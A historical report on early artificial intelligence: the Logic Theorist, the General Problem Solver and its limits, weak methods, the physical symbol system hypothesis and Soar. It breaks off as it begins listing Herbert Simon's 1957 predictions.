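# Predictions of human-level AI from the General Problem Solver to the collapse of the expert-systems market

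## Artificial intelligence in the 1950s: the first programs and the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem or diagnosing an illness. Its name comes from a 1955 research proposal. Within a few years, some of its founders predicted that machines would soon match people in all intellectual work; Herbert Simon made some of the best-known predictions in 1957. Such machines did not appear in that time, and confidence fell during the 1970s. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, mostly for expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from specialists to problems in one narrow field. Companies built an industry on them that grew and collapsed within about ten years.

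In this report, "strong AI" and "human-level AI" both mean a machine that can do all the intellectual work a person can do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently, for the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things. On Searle's view, a machine could do all of a person's intellectual work and still have no mind. The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were mainly about what machines would be able to do, although Simon at times made both kinds of claim.

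### Symbols, operators and search trees

Computers of the early 1950s mostly did arithmetic, but the numbers in their memory can stand for anything. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Claude Shannon, 1950) describes a code in which 0 is an empty square, 1 is a white pawn, −1 is a black pawn, and so on up to the kings, so that 64 numbers describe the pieces on a board. Numbers used this way are symbols, and a program that changes them according to the rules of chess is making moves.

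A sliding puzzle supplies the rest of the vocabulary. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one gap, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers run in order, with the gap at the bottom right. Suppose the puzzle starts three slides from the end. The player has three choices:

```
start         slide 1 down   slide 7 up    slide 4 left
1 2 3         . 2 3          1 2 3         1 2 3
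. 4 5         1 4 5          7 4 5         4 . 5
7 8 6         7 8 6          . 8 6         7 8 6
```

An operator is a permitted step from one situation to another, which in this puzzle means sliding a tile. Applying every permitted operator to the start, then to each result, and so on, produces a branching set of situations called a search tree. This one has 3 situations after one slide, 8 after two and 24 after three, counting slides that undo the last. Every two further slides multiply the number by eight, so a solution twenty slides long is among more than a billion sequences. Researchers came to call this kind of growth the combinatorial explosion.

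The usual remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually shortens a search but does not guarantee a solution. One heuristic for the puzzle is to count the tiles that are out of place and take the slide that leaves the fewest. Sliding 4 to the left leaves two tiles out of place, and the other slides leave four, so the rule picks the 4. The gap is now in the centre and has four neighbours:

```
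slide 2 down   slide 4 right   slide 5 left   slide 8 up
1 . 3          1 2 3           1 2 3          1 2 3
4 2 5          . 4 5           4 5 .          4 8 5
7 8 6          7 8 6           7 8 6          7 . 6
```

Sliding 5 to the left leaves only the 6 out of place, and sliding the 6 up finishes the puzzle. A program following the rule would have examined 10 of the 35 situations in the tree to that depth. But in harder positions the player has to push some tiles out of their proper places before the last ones can go in, and there the rule favors the wrong moves.

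Chess has the same structure, but its tree is too large to search completely. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives about 10^120 possible continuations from the opening position. A machine checking one of them every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program that played respectably would have to leave nearly all of the tree unexplored, and how well it played would depend on how well it chose which continuations to examine.

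### Newell, Simon, Shaw and the Dartmouth meeting

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw were the first to get a heuristic program of this kind working on problems that educated adults find hard. Newell had studied physics at Stanford, where he took courses from George Polya, a mathematician whose book *How to Solve It* introduced many readers to heuristic, then a name for the art of discovery. He went on to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, where he helped run a full-scale simulation of an Air Force early-warning station. He and Shaw, a RAND programmer, used a calculating machine to work out the radar pictures the crews needed and print them as maps. Simon, a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (now Carnegie Mellon University) who studied how people in organisations make decisions, had come to RAND as a consultant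 in 1952. Simon (1997) recalled in *Allen Newell* that all three men concluded from the maps that such machines could do more than arithmetic.

In the autumn of 1954 Newell heard a talk about a running program that learned to recognise letters, and immediately decided to study human thinking by simulating it. He moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon, while Shaw stayed at RAND with the computer. They began with chess, but soon looked for something simpler and tried geometry. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports that they dropped geometry because it would have meant simulating diagrams and visual perception. Symbolic logic avoided this difficulty. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), it also helped that Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had set out to derive mathematics from logic.

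The result was the Logic Theorist. Simon worked through it by hand on 15 December 1955 and told a class the next month that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. No computer could run the program yet, so the group tested it with people, including Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students, each carrying out one part of it.

Meanwhile, another group was planning a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire under the name "artificial intelligence", which the mathematician John McCarthy had chosen. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten men to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. McCarthy and colleagues expected that a well-chosen group could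 make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They conceded that existing computers might be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of those computers. They were confident partly because, on that view, a few good ideas about programming could bring a lot of progress without new machines.

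Newell and Simon came to Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 with a program that did not yet run completely on any machine. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, whose account Moews and Shrager follow, it was nevertheless the only working intelligent program at the meeting. Simon remembered the other participants paying it little attention. On 9 August, the program produced its first machine proof on RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC. Histories often date the field from Dartmouth, but McCarthy pointed out in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that speculation about thinking machines was much older.

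### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

A proof in logic is a sequence of statements in which each one is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or a consequence of statements before it. One could look for a proof by deriving consequences from the axioms until the desired theorem turned up, but the number of permitted derivations is enormous. The Logic Theorist started at the other end, with the theorem, and used four methods to connect it to something already in its memory:

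- Substitution looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that becomes the desired expression when one replaces its variables or rewrites its connectives by their definitions. If one exists, the proof is complete.
- Detachment applies when the goal is B and the memory holds "A implies B". Proving A would then be enough, so A becomes the new goal.
- Forward chaining applies when the goal is "a implies c" and the memory holds "a implies b". The new goal is "b implies c".
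- Backward chaining starts from the same goal but uses a known "b implies c", which leaves "a implies b" to prove.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, illustrate the search with the theorem "p implies p", where p stands for any statement. Substitution comes first and finds nothing suitable. Detachment then finds a known theorem that can be rewritten as "p implies (p implies p)", which makes p the new goal, but an arbitrary statement cannot be proved. Forward chaining finds "p implies (p or p)" in memory, which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove. This is an axiom, so the proof is complete. The steps form a search tree with the theorem at its root and a new goal at the end of each branch.

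The Logic Theorist used heuristics to keep its search tree small. Before trying to match two expressions in detail, it computed a rough description of each, based on the number of levels, distinct variables and places for variables, and went on only if the descriptions agreed. This cut the theorems it tried for substitution to about a tenth of those in memory. Working backward also helped, because the form of the goal ruled out most substitutions before the program had generated them. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive procedure would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

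In the main experiment, the program tried to prove the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in the book's order, and succeeded with 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute on the JOHNNIAC, which performed some 15,000 operations a second, and most of the others took one to five minutes. A few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with the number of steps in the proof.

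This score depended a good deal on the book's order, because Whitehead and Russell had arranged their chapter so that each result prepared the way for later ones. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved theorem 2.12 in one step, in about 10 seconds. With only the axioms, it failed. When the experimenters added a single theorem, 2.03, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes. But extra theorems could also slow the program down. It took 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with everything in memory, because it had so many dead ends to explore, and about 15 minutes with just the axioms and theorem 2.16.

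Later work supports the 38 proofs as a good measure of what the method could do. Moews and Shrager ran the 1956 version, which until then only people had executed. After repairing several faults, including one that caused an endless loop, they got correct proofs of 40 of the same 52 theorems. They also found that the published program could establish that a proof existed but could not print it. The program's most admired result is a proof of theorem 2.85, which was not one of the 52. The proof was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him.

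### From logic to thinking in general

Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed that the right way to explain how a person solves a problem is to write a program that goes through the same process, much as a physicist explains a circuit by writing down its equations. The Logic Theorist was their first example, and they regarded its success in finding proofs as the most important evidence for the theory. Problem solving had seemed mysterious because nobody could see how simple steps could solve a hard problem. The program was a complete list of simple steps that did so, and in their view "nothing more need be added to the constitution of a successful problem solver."

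Newell and colleagues also pointed to resemblances between the program's behaviour and people's. Like students, it did better when easier results came first, and a hint could help it solve a problem it had failed on. It broke problems into smaller ones. It also kept to one method until it ran out of candidates, which looked like what psychologists call "set", a readiness to respond in a particular way. These resemblances led them to expect that the program in a person's head for solving mathematical problems would resemble, in many respects, the one that person used to choose a chess move. Of their claims, this one mattered most for later forecasts. If it was right, an account of proof in logic was already the start of an account of thinking in general.

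They knew the standard objection that two systems can produce the same result by different processes. They replied that a theory which demonstrably solves the problems deserves more credit than theories never shown to solve any. That reply has some force for logic, but it was thin support for a general theory. The comparison with people was only qualitative, and the group was still preparing experiments to compare human subjects' work with the program's in detail. The program could store theorems and, in one variant, favour those that had been useful before, but it could not acquire a new method. Its success in logic was also little evidence about tasks in which the goal and the permitted steps are not specified in advance.

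### Chess and proof as the core of intelligence

Many researchers of the time did not see this last gap as serious, because they thought that logic and chess already contained what was essential. Shannon recommended chess partly for practical reasons, because its moves and goal were sharply defined and it was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He also noted that people generally believed that skilful play required thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines could think or narrow what they meant by thinking. Shannon hoped that work on chess would help researchers tackle more important problems, and he listed translation between languages, logical deduction and simplified military decisions among the developments possible "in the immediate future".

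The choice also reflected an old ranking of human abilities. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes a long tradition of treating chess as the summit of intellectual accomplishment and skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. The Computer History Museum traces the pioneers' outlook to a line of Western philosophy that begins with Aristotle and ranks reason above bodily, emotional and social abilities. On this view, if reason separates people from animals, logic must be the basis of intelligence. Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011).

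In 1983, McCorduck and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, described this as a kind of faith. They wrote that the early researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that one could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. They added that the researchers should have had doubts, because some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage.

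A more direct way to test the belief that the same principles lay behind chess, logic and everything else was to build one program that could work in several fields. The Logic Theorist could not provide this test because, as Laird and Rosenbloom observe, all its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on a successor, the General Problem Solver, which relied on means-ends analysis, a method of choosing steps that reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal.

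## How the General Problem Solver worked and what it could solve

The General Problem Solver (GPS) grew out of evidence that the Logic Theorist did not solve problems quite as people do. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems and analysed the transcripts. *In Pursuit of Mind* recounts that people tended to choose a rule because it would help them get from what they had to what they wanted, which the Logic Theorist's structure could not account for. By October 1957 the group had a flowchart of a program that chose its steps in this way. They wanted the program to be both a theory of human problem solving and a single system that could handle many kinds of task.

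The first of several versions of GPS ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC and soon outgrew the machine's 4,096 words of memory, so the group rewrote it for IBM machines with about 32,000. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes only the overall plan. The best source for the details is *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963), a manual for programmers that follows one problem through the program decision by decision.

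### Goals, differences and the table of connections

*In Pursuit of Mind* illustrates means-ends analysis with a journey from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference between the traveller's location and her destination is more than 2,000 miles. Flying reduces a difference of that size, so she chooses it as her operator before she knows whether she can use it. She is not at an airport and has no ticket. She treats each obstacle as a smaller problem with its own difference to reduce, and might take a taxi to get to the airport.

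GPS did this with three types of goal:

- Transform: turn situation A into situation B.
- Reduce: remove or lessen a particular difference between A and B.
- Apply: use a particular operator on A.

Given a transform goal, to get from situation A to situation B, GPS first compares the two. If they match, GPS has reached the goal. If they do not, it picks out a difference and creates a reduce goal for it. Reducing the difference produces a new situation, A′, and GPS creates another transform goal to get from A′ to B.

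For a reduce goal, GPS looks in the table of connections, which lists the operators relevant to each kind of difference. It picks an operator it has not yet tried for this goal, quickly checks that the operator looks usable, and creates an apply goal.

For an apply goal, GPS compares A with the conditions the operator requires. If A meets them, the operator produces A′. If not, GPS treats the mismatch as another difference and creates a reduce goal to remove it before returning to the operator, as when the traveller looks for a taxi.

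The three types of goal therefore lead to one another until GPS reaches an operator that it can apply at once. The goals form a tree, and GPS works on one at a time. After achieving a goal, it returns to the one above, but if it fails, it can go back and try another operator. For each goal, GPS records the desired result, what it has already tried and which other goals are connected, so that it can return later and try something new.

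An ordinary search tree underlies the tree of goals. GPS tried only the operators that the table linked to the difference it was working on, whereas a blind search would try every permitted operator in every situation.

This alone would not have kept GPS from looping. In logic, for instance, swapping the two sides of an expression twice restores the original. GPS therefore checked each new goal against the goals already in its memory, and each new expression against those it had already derived. It also had a ranking of differences from hard to easy. When it created a reduce goal, it compared the difference with one from an earlier goal and could reject the new goal if it seemed to replace an easy problem with a harder one. GPS also had limits on running time and on the depth of the tree.

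These procedures belonged to what Newell called the core of the program, which dealt only with objects, operators and differences, without reference to logic or any other subject. A separate part, the task environment, held the information specific to one class of problems: the operators, the table of connections, the ranking of differences, and routines for comparing two objects. Moving GPS to a new subject meant replacing the task environment and leaving the core unchanged.

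This separation was the basis for calling the program general, but it left people with a lot to do. GPS-2-2 had only two complete task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. The core took up about 4,700 words of memory, the logic environment 2,100 and the puzzle 900. The puzzle also needed a special routine for its operators, because the form used for the rules of logic did not suit boat trips. Newell's instructions for adding another environment cover some twenty items. UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short set of teaching notes, describes the program as an attempt to build a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area if somebody supplied the knowledge about that area.

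### Ten goals for one logic problem

The problem in Newell's guide is to turn R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. The letters stand for any statements, the dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⊃ means "implies". In words, GPS starts with "R, and if not P then Q" and has to reach "Q or P, and R", which means the same thing. It has a list of permitted rules, of which it will need two:

- The swap rule turns A·B into B·A, or A∨B into B∨A.
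- The implication rule turns A⊃B into ¬A∨B.

GPS solves the problem with ten goals:

| Goal | What GPS tries to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R | Difference: the two main parts are in the wrong positions |
| 2 | Reduce this difference | The table of connections leads to the swap rule |
| 3 | Apply the swap rule to the whole expression | (¬P⊃Q)·R |
| 4 | Transform (¬P⊃Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | Difference: the left part has ⊃ in place of ∨ |
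| 5 | Reduce this difference | The table leads to the implication rule |
| 6 | Apply the implication rule to the left part | (P∨Q)·R |
| 7 | Transform (P∨Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | Difference: P and Q are in the wrong positions |
| 8 | Reduce this difference | The table leads to the swap rule |
| 9 | Apply the swap rule to the left part | (Q∨P)·R |
| 10 | Transform (Q∨P)·R into (Q∨P)·R | No difference remains |

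At goal 1, GPS compares the two expressions as wholes. Both have a dot as their main connective, neither has a "not" in front, and both contain P, Q and R once each. They differ only in arrangement, with R on the left of one and on the right of the other.

Under goal 2, GPS finds two forms of the swap rule, one for ∨ and one for the dot. It rejects the ∨ form because the expression it has to change is joined by a dot, and accepts the other, A·B → B·A. To apply this rule, it has to match A with R and B with ¬P⊃Q. Matching a variable with an expression also counts as a difference, but GPS can always remove this kind of difference by substitution, so it substitutes immediately without creating a new goal.

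At goal 5, GPS uses its ranking of differences. A wrong connective inside the left part ranks as easier to fix than a wrong arrangement of the whole, so GPS treats this as progress and continues. The implication rule then puts a "not" in front of ¬P, and the two negations cancel. When GPS finds no more differences at goal 10, it marks goals 7, 4 and 1 as solved in turn and stops.

The example shows well how the parts fit together, but it involves hardly any search. Every operator worked the first time, and GPS never rejected a goal or had to back up. Newell pointed this out and noted that harder problems would involve features that this one did not use.

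Memory was a serious constraint on harder problems. Each goal took 100 to 150 words of memory, and GPS never erased one, although it could move goals to auxiliary storage. The program had at most 16,000 words of working space, enough for about 107 to 160 goals if it stored nothing else, so even a moderately branching search would fill it quickly.

### How fast a search grows

If every situation offers B choices and a solution takes D steps, there are B^D sequences to consider. Newell and Simon give this formula in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), a lecture on what two decades of such programs had taught them. With ten choices at each of ten steps, there are 10^10, or ten billion, sequences. A machine checking a thousand per second would need about 116 days to check them all.

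If the problem splits into two independent parts of five steps each, each part has 10^5 sequences. The total is then 2×10^5, which the same machine would finish in 200 seconds. A good choice of subgoals can split a problem this way, here cutting the work by a factor of 50,000.

The table of connections also saves work by reducing the number of choices. If only three of the ten operators are relevant at each step, ten steps give 3^10 sequences, or 59,049. But the number still grows exponentially, and at twenty steps it is about 3.5 billion. Newell and Simon wrote that, in their experience, choosing operators more selectively only postpones the explosion in the number of sequences, except in unusually well-structured problems.

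Splitting has more potential, but it is often unavailable, partly because the program has to know where to split. Otherwise it has to guess which situation lies halfway along the solution, and each wrong guess can add another 2×10^5 sequences to the search. After 50,000 guesses, it has done as much work as if it had never split the problem.

The other reason is that the parts may interfere with each other. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* mentions a standard example, the Sussman anomaly, among the reasons the program was less general than it looked. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Suppose a program handles these two requirements one at a time. If it puts A on B first, after moving C to the table, it has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, it builds a tower with A at the bottom, which it has to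 take apart to free A. The shortest solution mixes the two by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

People seemed able to find useful intermediate points. In the transcripts, they briefly ignored the details of a rule, sketched a few steps, and then filled in what they had left out. Newell and Simon copied this in an extension called Planning GPS, which first solved a simplified version of the problem and then used the result to guide its solution of the full one. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, it was the first planning program to work at more than one level of abstraction. But neither it nor the similar programs that followed could move between outline and detail as freely as people did.

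### Ernst and Newell's eleven tasks

By the mid-1960s, researchers did not yet know how far beyond logic GPS could go. To find out, Ernst and Newell extended the range of problems the program could accept while keeping its problem-solving methods fixed. They reported this work in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967) and described it at length in a book, *GPS* (1969). Keeping the methods fixed was sensible. If they had added a new method for each task, GPS would have become a collection of special-purpose programs, and they would have learned little about means-ends analysis from its success.

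They gave GPS eleven tasks:

| Task | What GPS had to do |
|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | Get three of each across a river in a two-person boat, without letting cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank |
| Father and sons | Get a father and two sons across a river in a boat that can carry the father alone or both sons |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one |
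| Monkey and bananas | Get a monkey to bananas that hang out of its reach, with the help of a box |
| Three coins | Make three coins show the same face in exactly three moves, turning over two coins each time |
| Water jugs | Measure out a given amount of water with two jugs of other sizes |
| Bridges of Königsberg | Find a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once |
| Integration | Find the integral of a mathematical expression |
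| Predicate calculus | Prove a theorem in a form of logic that can express "all" and "some" |
| Parsing | Work out the grammatical structure of a sentence |
| Letter series | Continue a sequence of letters |

This was a wide range for one set of methods, covering grammar and calculus as well as puzzles, and GPS solved every task that had a solution. But the tasks were small, and people had already decided which objects, operators and differences mattered in each. How well GPS worked depended largely on whether those differences were a good guide to the next step, as three of the puzzles show.

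#### The Tower of Hanoi

GPS solved the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. The puzzle suits means-ends analysis almost perfectly, as long as the program treats a misplaced larger disc as a more serious difference than a misplaced smaller one.

Suppose three discs are on peg A and have to go to peg C. The most serious difference is that the largest disc is on A. It can move to C only when nothing is on top of it and C is empty, so the other two discs must go to B. Before the middle disc can go to B, the smallest must be out of the way on C. GPS can therefore work out the first four moves from these obstacles: the smallest disc goes to C, the middle disc to B, the smallest to B and the largest to C. The same reasoning then sends the smallest disc to A, the middle disc to C and the smallest to C, which completes the task in seven moves, the minimum.

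The method works here because once the largest disc is on C, GPS can move the others without disturbing it. The subproblems are not completely independent, but GPS can solve them in order from the largest disc to the smallest without having to undo its placement of the larger discs. GPS did not discover this order itself, because people supplied the ranking of differences.

#### The water jugs

GPS also solved the water jug puzzle, but only by chance. A version with a five-gallon jug and an eight-gallon jug shows why. The aim is to have exactly two gallons in the smaller jug. One solution is to fill the smaller jug, pour it into the larger one, fill the smaller jug again, and use it to top up the larger one. The larger jug has room for only three more gallons, so two gallons remain in the smaller jug.

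During this solution, the smaller jug contains 0, 5, 0, 5 and then 2 gallons, so its distance from the target is 2, 3, 2, 3 and then 0. This difference shows no progress until the last step, so it gives a program no good basis for choosing the right pour over a wrong one.

GPS could succeed anyway because the puzzle is small. Filling a jug, emptying it or pouring from one to the other always leaves at least one jug full or empty, which limits this version to 26 possible situations. A program that avoids repeating itself will soon come upon the answer. In a larger problem with equally uninformative differences, the search could go on indefinitely.

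The method can also have trouble with river-crossing puzzles. The usual solution to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle takes eleven crossings, and two people have to row back on the sixth. If the difference is the number of people still on the wrong bank, this step increases it, so a program that always tries to reduce the difference will tend to avoid the step.

#### The bridges of Königsberg

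The walk across the seven bridges is impossible, but GPS did not detect this. Leonhard Euler had proved the walk impossible in the eighteenth century with a simple argument. The bridges joined four pieces of land. Each time a walk passes through one of them, it uses up two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. Only the places where the walk starts and ends can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but all four places in Königsberg did.

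Euler's argument covers every possible walk. GPS had operators for crossing a bridge and could search for a way to cross the bridges that remained. Since a walk can cross six of the seven, GPS could repeatedly come within one bridge of success. But it had no operator for counting the bridges at each place, and its methods would not have led it to create one. Even running out of options would not have proved the walk impossible, because GPS discarded operators that looked unpromising without establishing that they were useless.

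The bridges are a harder test of general intelligence than the puzzles GPS could solve, because they require a new way of looking at the problem. Solving a problem often depends on choosing which features of the situation to represent and which operators to allow, and GPS left that choice to the programmer. *In Pursuit of Mind* identifies this as one of the program's main weaknesses. In 1976 Newell and Simon still considered how a machine could make that choice to be a question at the frontier of research.

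### What generality cost

Widening the range of problems GPS could handle caused Ernst and Newell's version to fail on some logic problems that an earlier version had solved, even though they had not weakened its methods.

Newell's guide to GPS-2-2 helps to explain why. The earlier logic environment contained procedures written only for logic, including one that handled strings of negation signs and others that tested whether a rule was worth trying on an expression. GPS-2-2 detected that R was on the wrong side by comparing the letters in each half of the expression, which is useful in a logic problem but meaningless in a problem about a jug of water.

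Ernst and Newell needed a single way of describing problems about jugs, discs, sentences and integrals, so that the same methods could work on all of them. The description had to be flexible enough to express very different tasks, but regular enough for the fixed methods to use. A procedure that compares all these objects in the same way cannot take advantage of what is special about one of them. It also has to interpret and store more, which leaves less time and memory for the search.

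Ernst and Newell put the memory needed to represent one chessboard in GPS at about 1,000 locations, whereas Shannon's code of 1950 had used 64 numbers. Shannon's program would only ever deal with chess, so the position of a number in the list could indicate its square. GPS had to describe the board explicitly, in a format that any of its tasks could use. Its programming language built such descriptions out of lists, in which every word of memory held one symbol and a link to the next word. This came to about 16 locations per square, which is not many for a list that has to identify the square, record what is on it and connect it to the rest of the board.

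GPS also treated each new position as a new object. A chess move usually changes only two squares, but GPS would have needed another thousand words of memory to store the whole board again. GPS-2-2 had 16,000 words of working space, which would have held 16 positions and no goals. A program looking just two moves ahead in a typical position, with 30 choices for each side, has 900 positions to consider.

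A larger memory would have eased this problem, and later programs recorded the effects of a move more efficiently. The logic result is harder to attribute to hardware. It suggested that making a program more general could make it worse at tasks it already did well, because its earlier success had depended partly on knowledge of one subject. If so, GPS was weaker evidence for human-level AI than its name implied. Progress would require a great deal of knowledge about each subject, which GPS had no way to acquire.

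### Weak methods, symbols and Soar

Newell examined this relation between generality and power in a 1969 study of what he and others came to call weak methods, which include means-ends analysis. A weak method needs very little information about a problem, so it can be applied to many problems, but for the same reason it does little to keep the search tree small. Newell and Simon later described weak methods as what a system falls back on when it lacks the knowledge to avoid searching.

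They contrasted this with problems that people understand well. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, and divides by A − C. Each step removes a visible difference between the equation and a solution. Means-ends analysis works here without any search, because algebra guarantees that none of the steps changes the answer. Scheduling problems have no such theory, so a program has to try many possibilities.

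According to Newell and Simon, chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more before choosing a move, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred, because they recognised familiar patterns and knew what to do about them. A program might need about 50,000 such patterns to play at that level. This was a considerable change from the hope that a few general principles would be enough. In the lecture, they warned against equating intelligence with the amount of search, and suggested that a system with enough knowledge would go straight to its goal.

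Newell and Simon's transcripts had already shown that people solving puzzles often made decisions without comparing their current position with the goal. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit. Told that D is 5, people quickly concluded that T is 0, since 5 + 5 is 10. Newell and Simon began to describe such behaviour with if-then rules, each of which applied whenever its conditions held. GPS, by contrast, tended to pursue one line into "a deeper and deeper hole", as *In Pursuit of Mind* puts it, because its subroutines took no account of the wider situation. If-then rules became central to the expert systems of the following decade.

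Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, judged that the search for general problem-solving strategies had failed. He thought the work had left a lasting theory that people solve unfamiliar problems by heuristic search, imagining possible actions and backing up when the results look poor. But he called the theory seriously incomplete because it does not explain where people get their way of representing a problem or their strategies for solving it. The Königsberg bridges problem had exposed much the same gap in GPS.

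Newell and Simon drew a more ambitious conclusion, the physical symbol system hypothesis. They proposed it in October 1975, in their lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can stand for things. It combines symbols into expressions and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the machine can carry out. Any general-purpose computer with enough memory can be such a system.

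Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon used "general intelligence" to mean the same scope of action that people have, within some limits of speed and complexity.

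The claim of sufficiency implies that strong AI is possible on a computer, but gives no date or method. A person could accept it and still believe that the necessary programs were centuries away, or that nobody would ever learn how to write them. Simon's 1957 forecasts also depended on the assumption that researchers would find suitable programs soon.

Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as empirical, so evidence could refute it. They cited as evidence for it the growing list of tasks that programs could perform, the success of programs as models of human thinking, and the lack of any rival theory stated in comparable detail. They acknowledged that few programs had reached professional standards and that machines remained far behind people at tasks involving vision or speech. Even so, they wrote that any limits to the hypothesis had yet to appear.

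Their evidence was stronger for the narrower claim that symbol systems could do many particular things that require intelligence in people. Most of the programs on their list each handled one kind of task, and their designers had chosen the representation in advance. GPS was relevant because it used the same methods on different tasks, but its record was mixed, and people had prepared every task for it. None of this counted against the hypothesis, since a better organised symbol system might succeed where GPS had failed.

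Newell kept looking for that organisation. In the early 1980s he and John Laird tried to build a system in which nobody would have to choose a method such as means-ends analysis beforehand. The appropriate method would result from how the system's knowledge of a task made it behave. Their program, which became Soar, stored its knowledge as if-then rules and used them to choose operators. When the rules did not settle what to do next, a situation its designers called an impasse, Soar automatically created a subgoal to resolve it.

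With Paul Rosenbloom, they added a form of learning called chunking. After Soar resolved an impasse, it turned the result into a new rule so that it could act directly the next time a similar situation came up. This addressed a limitation of GPS, which could solve the same kind of problem many times without getting better at it. Newell was still working on general problem solving twenty-five years after the first flowchart of GPS, and from 1983 until his death in 1992 he made Soar the centre of his research, as a candidate for a general theory of the mind.

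The name itself had drawn a complaint in April 1976, a month after Newell and Simon's lecture appeared in print. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) accused fellow AI researchers of several bad habits. One, according to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, was the use of "wishful mnemonics", McDermott's term for names that describe what programmers hope their code will do. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND, for instance, may persuade readers that it understands something before anyone has shown that it does.

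McDermott thought that the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement. He wrote that the initials had since become "a colorless term denoting a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles" (quoted on C2 Wiki), and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. The replacement is unkind but reasonably accurate. The network consists of situations linked by operators, and the local features are the differences that GPS found between its current situation and its goal.

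## The forecasts of human-level machines, 1957 to 1973

Simon made the period's best-known forecasts in November 1957, when GPS was little more than a flowchart. His main example was the Logic Theorist. By 1960 forecasters could also cite GPS. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who was more cautious than most, thought GPS might remove some of the restrictions that limited existing programs to narrow areas.

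Some forecasters gave dates for particular feats, such as winning the world chess championship, and others for a machine with the whole range of human abilities. Several attached conditions that later quotations leave out.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke in Pittsburgh at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose field applies mathematics to decisions such as how to schedule a factory. He and Newell wrote the speech together, which *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) acknowledges with a line from Genesis about the voice of Jacob and the hands of Esau.

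Simon spoke about the problems that his audience could not yet solve. He called a problem well-structured if it could be stated explicitly in numbers and there was a known, practical way to compute the answer. All other problems were ill-structured. Their variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Their goal may be vague, as in judging the quality of a school system. Or nobody may have a practical procedure for finding the answer. He thought that most of the important decisions in business were ill-structured. In extracts reproduced by the economics blog Conversable Economist, he went on to say that researchers now had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, and that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning.

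He warned his listeners that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, another played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music that a competent judge had told him was aesthetically interesting. On the strength of these programs and the speed of research, he predicted that within ten years a digital computer would:

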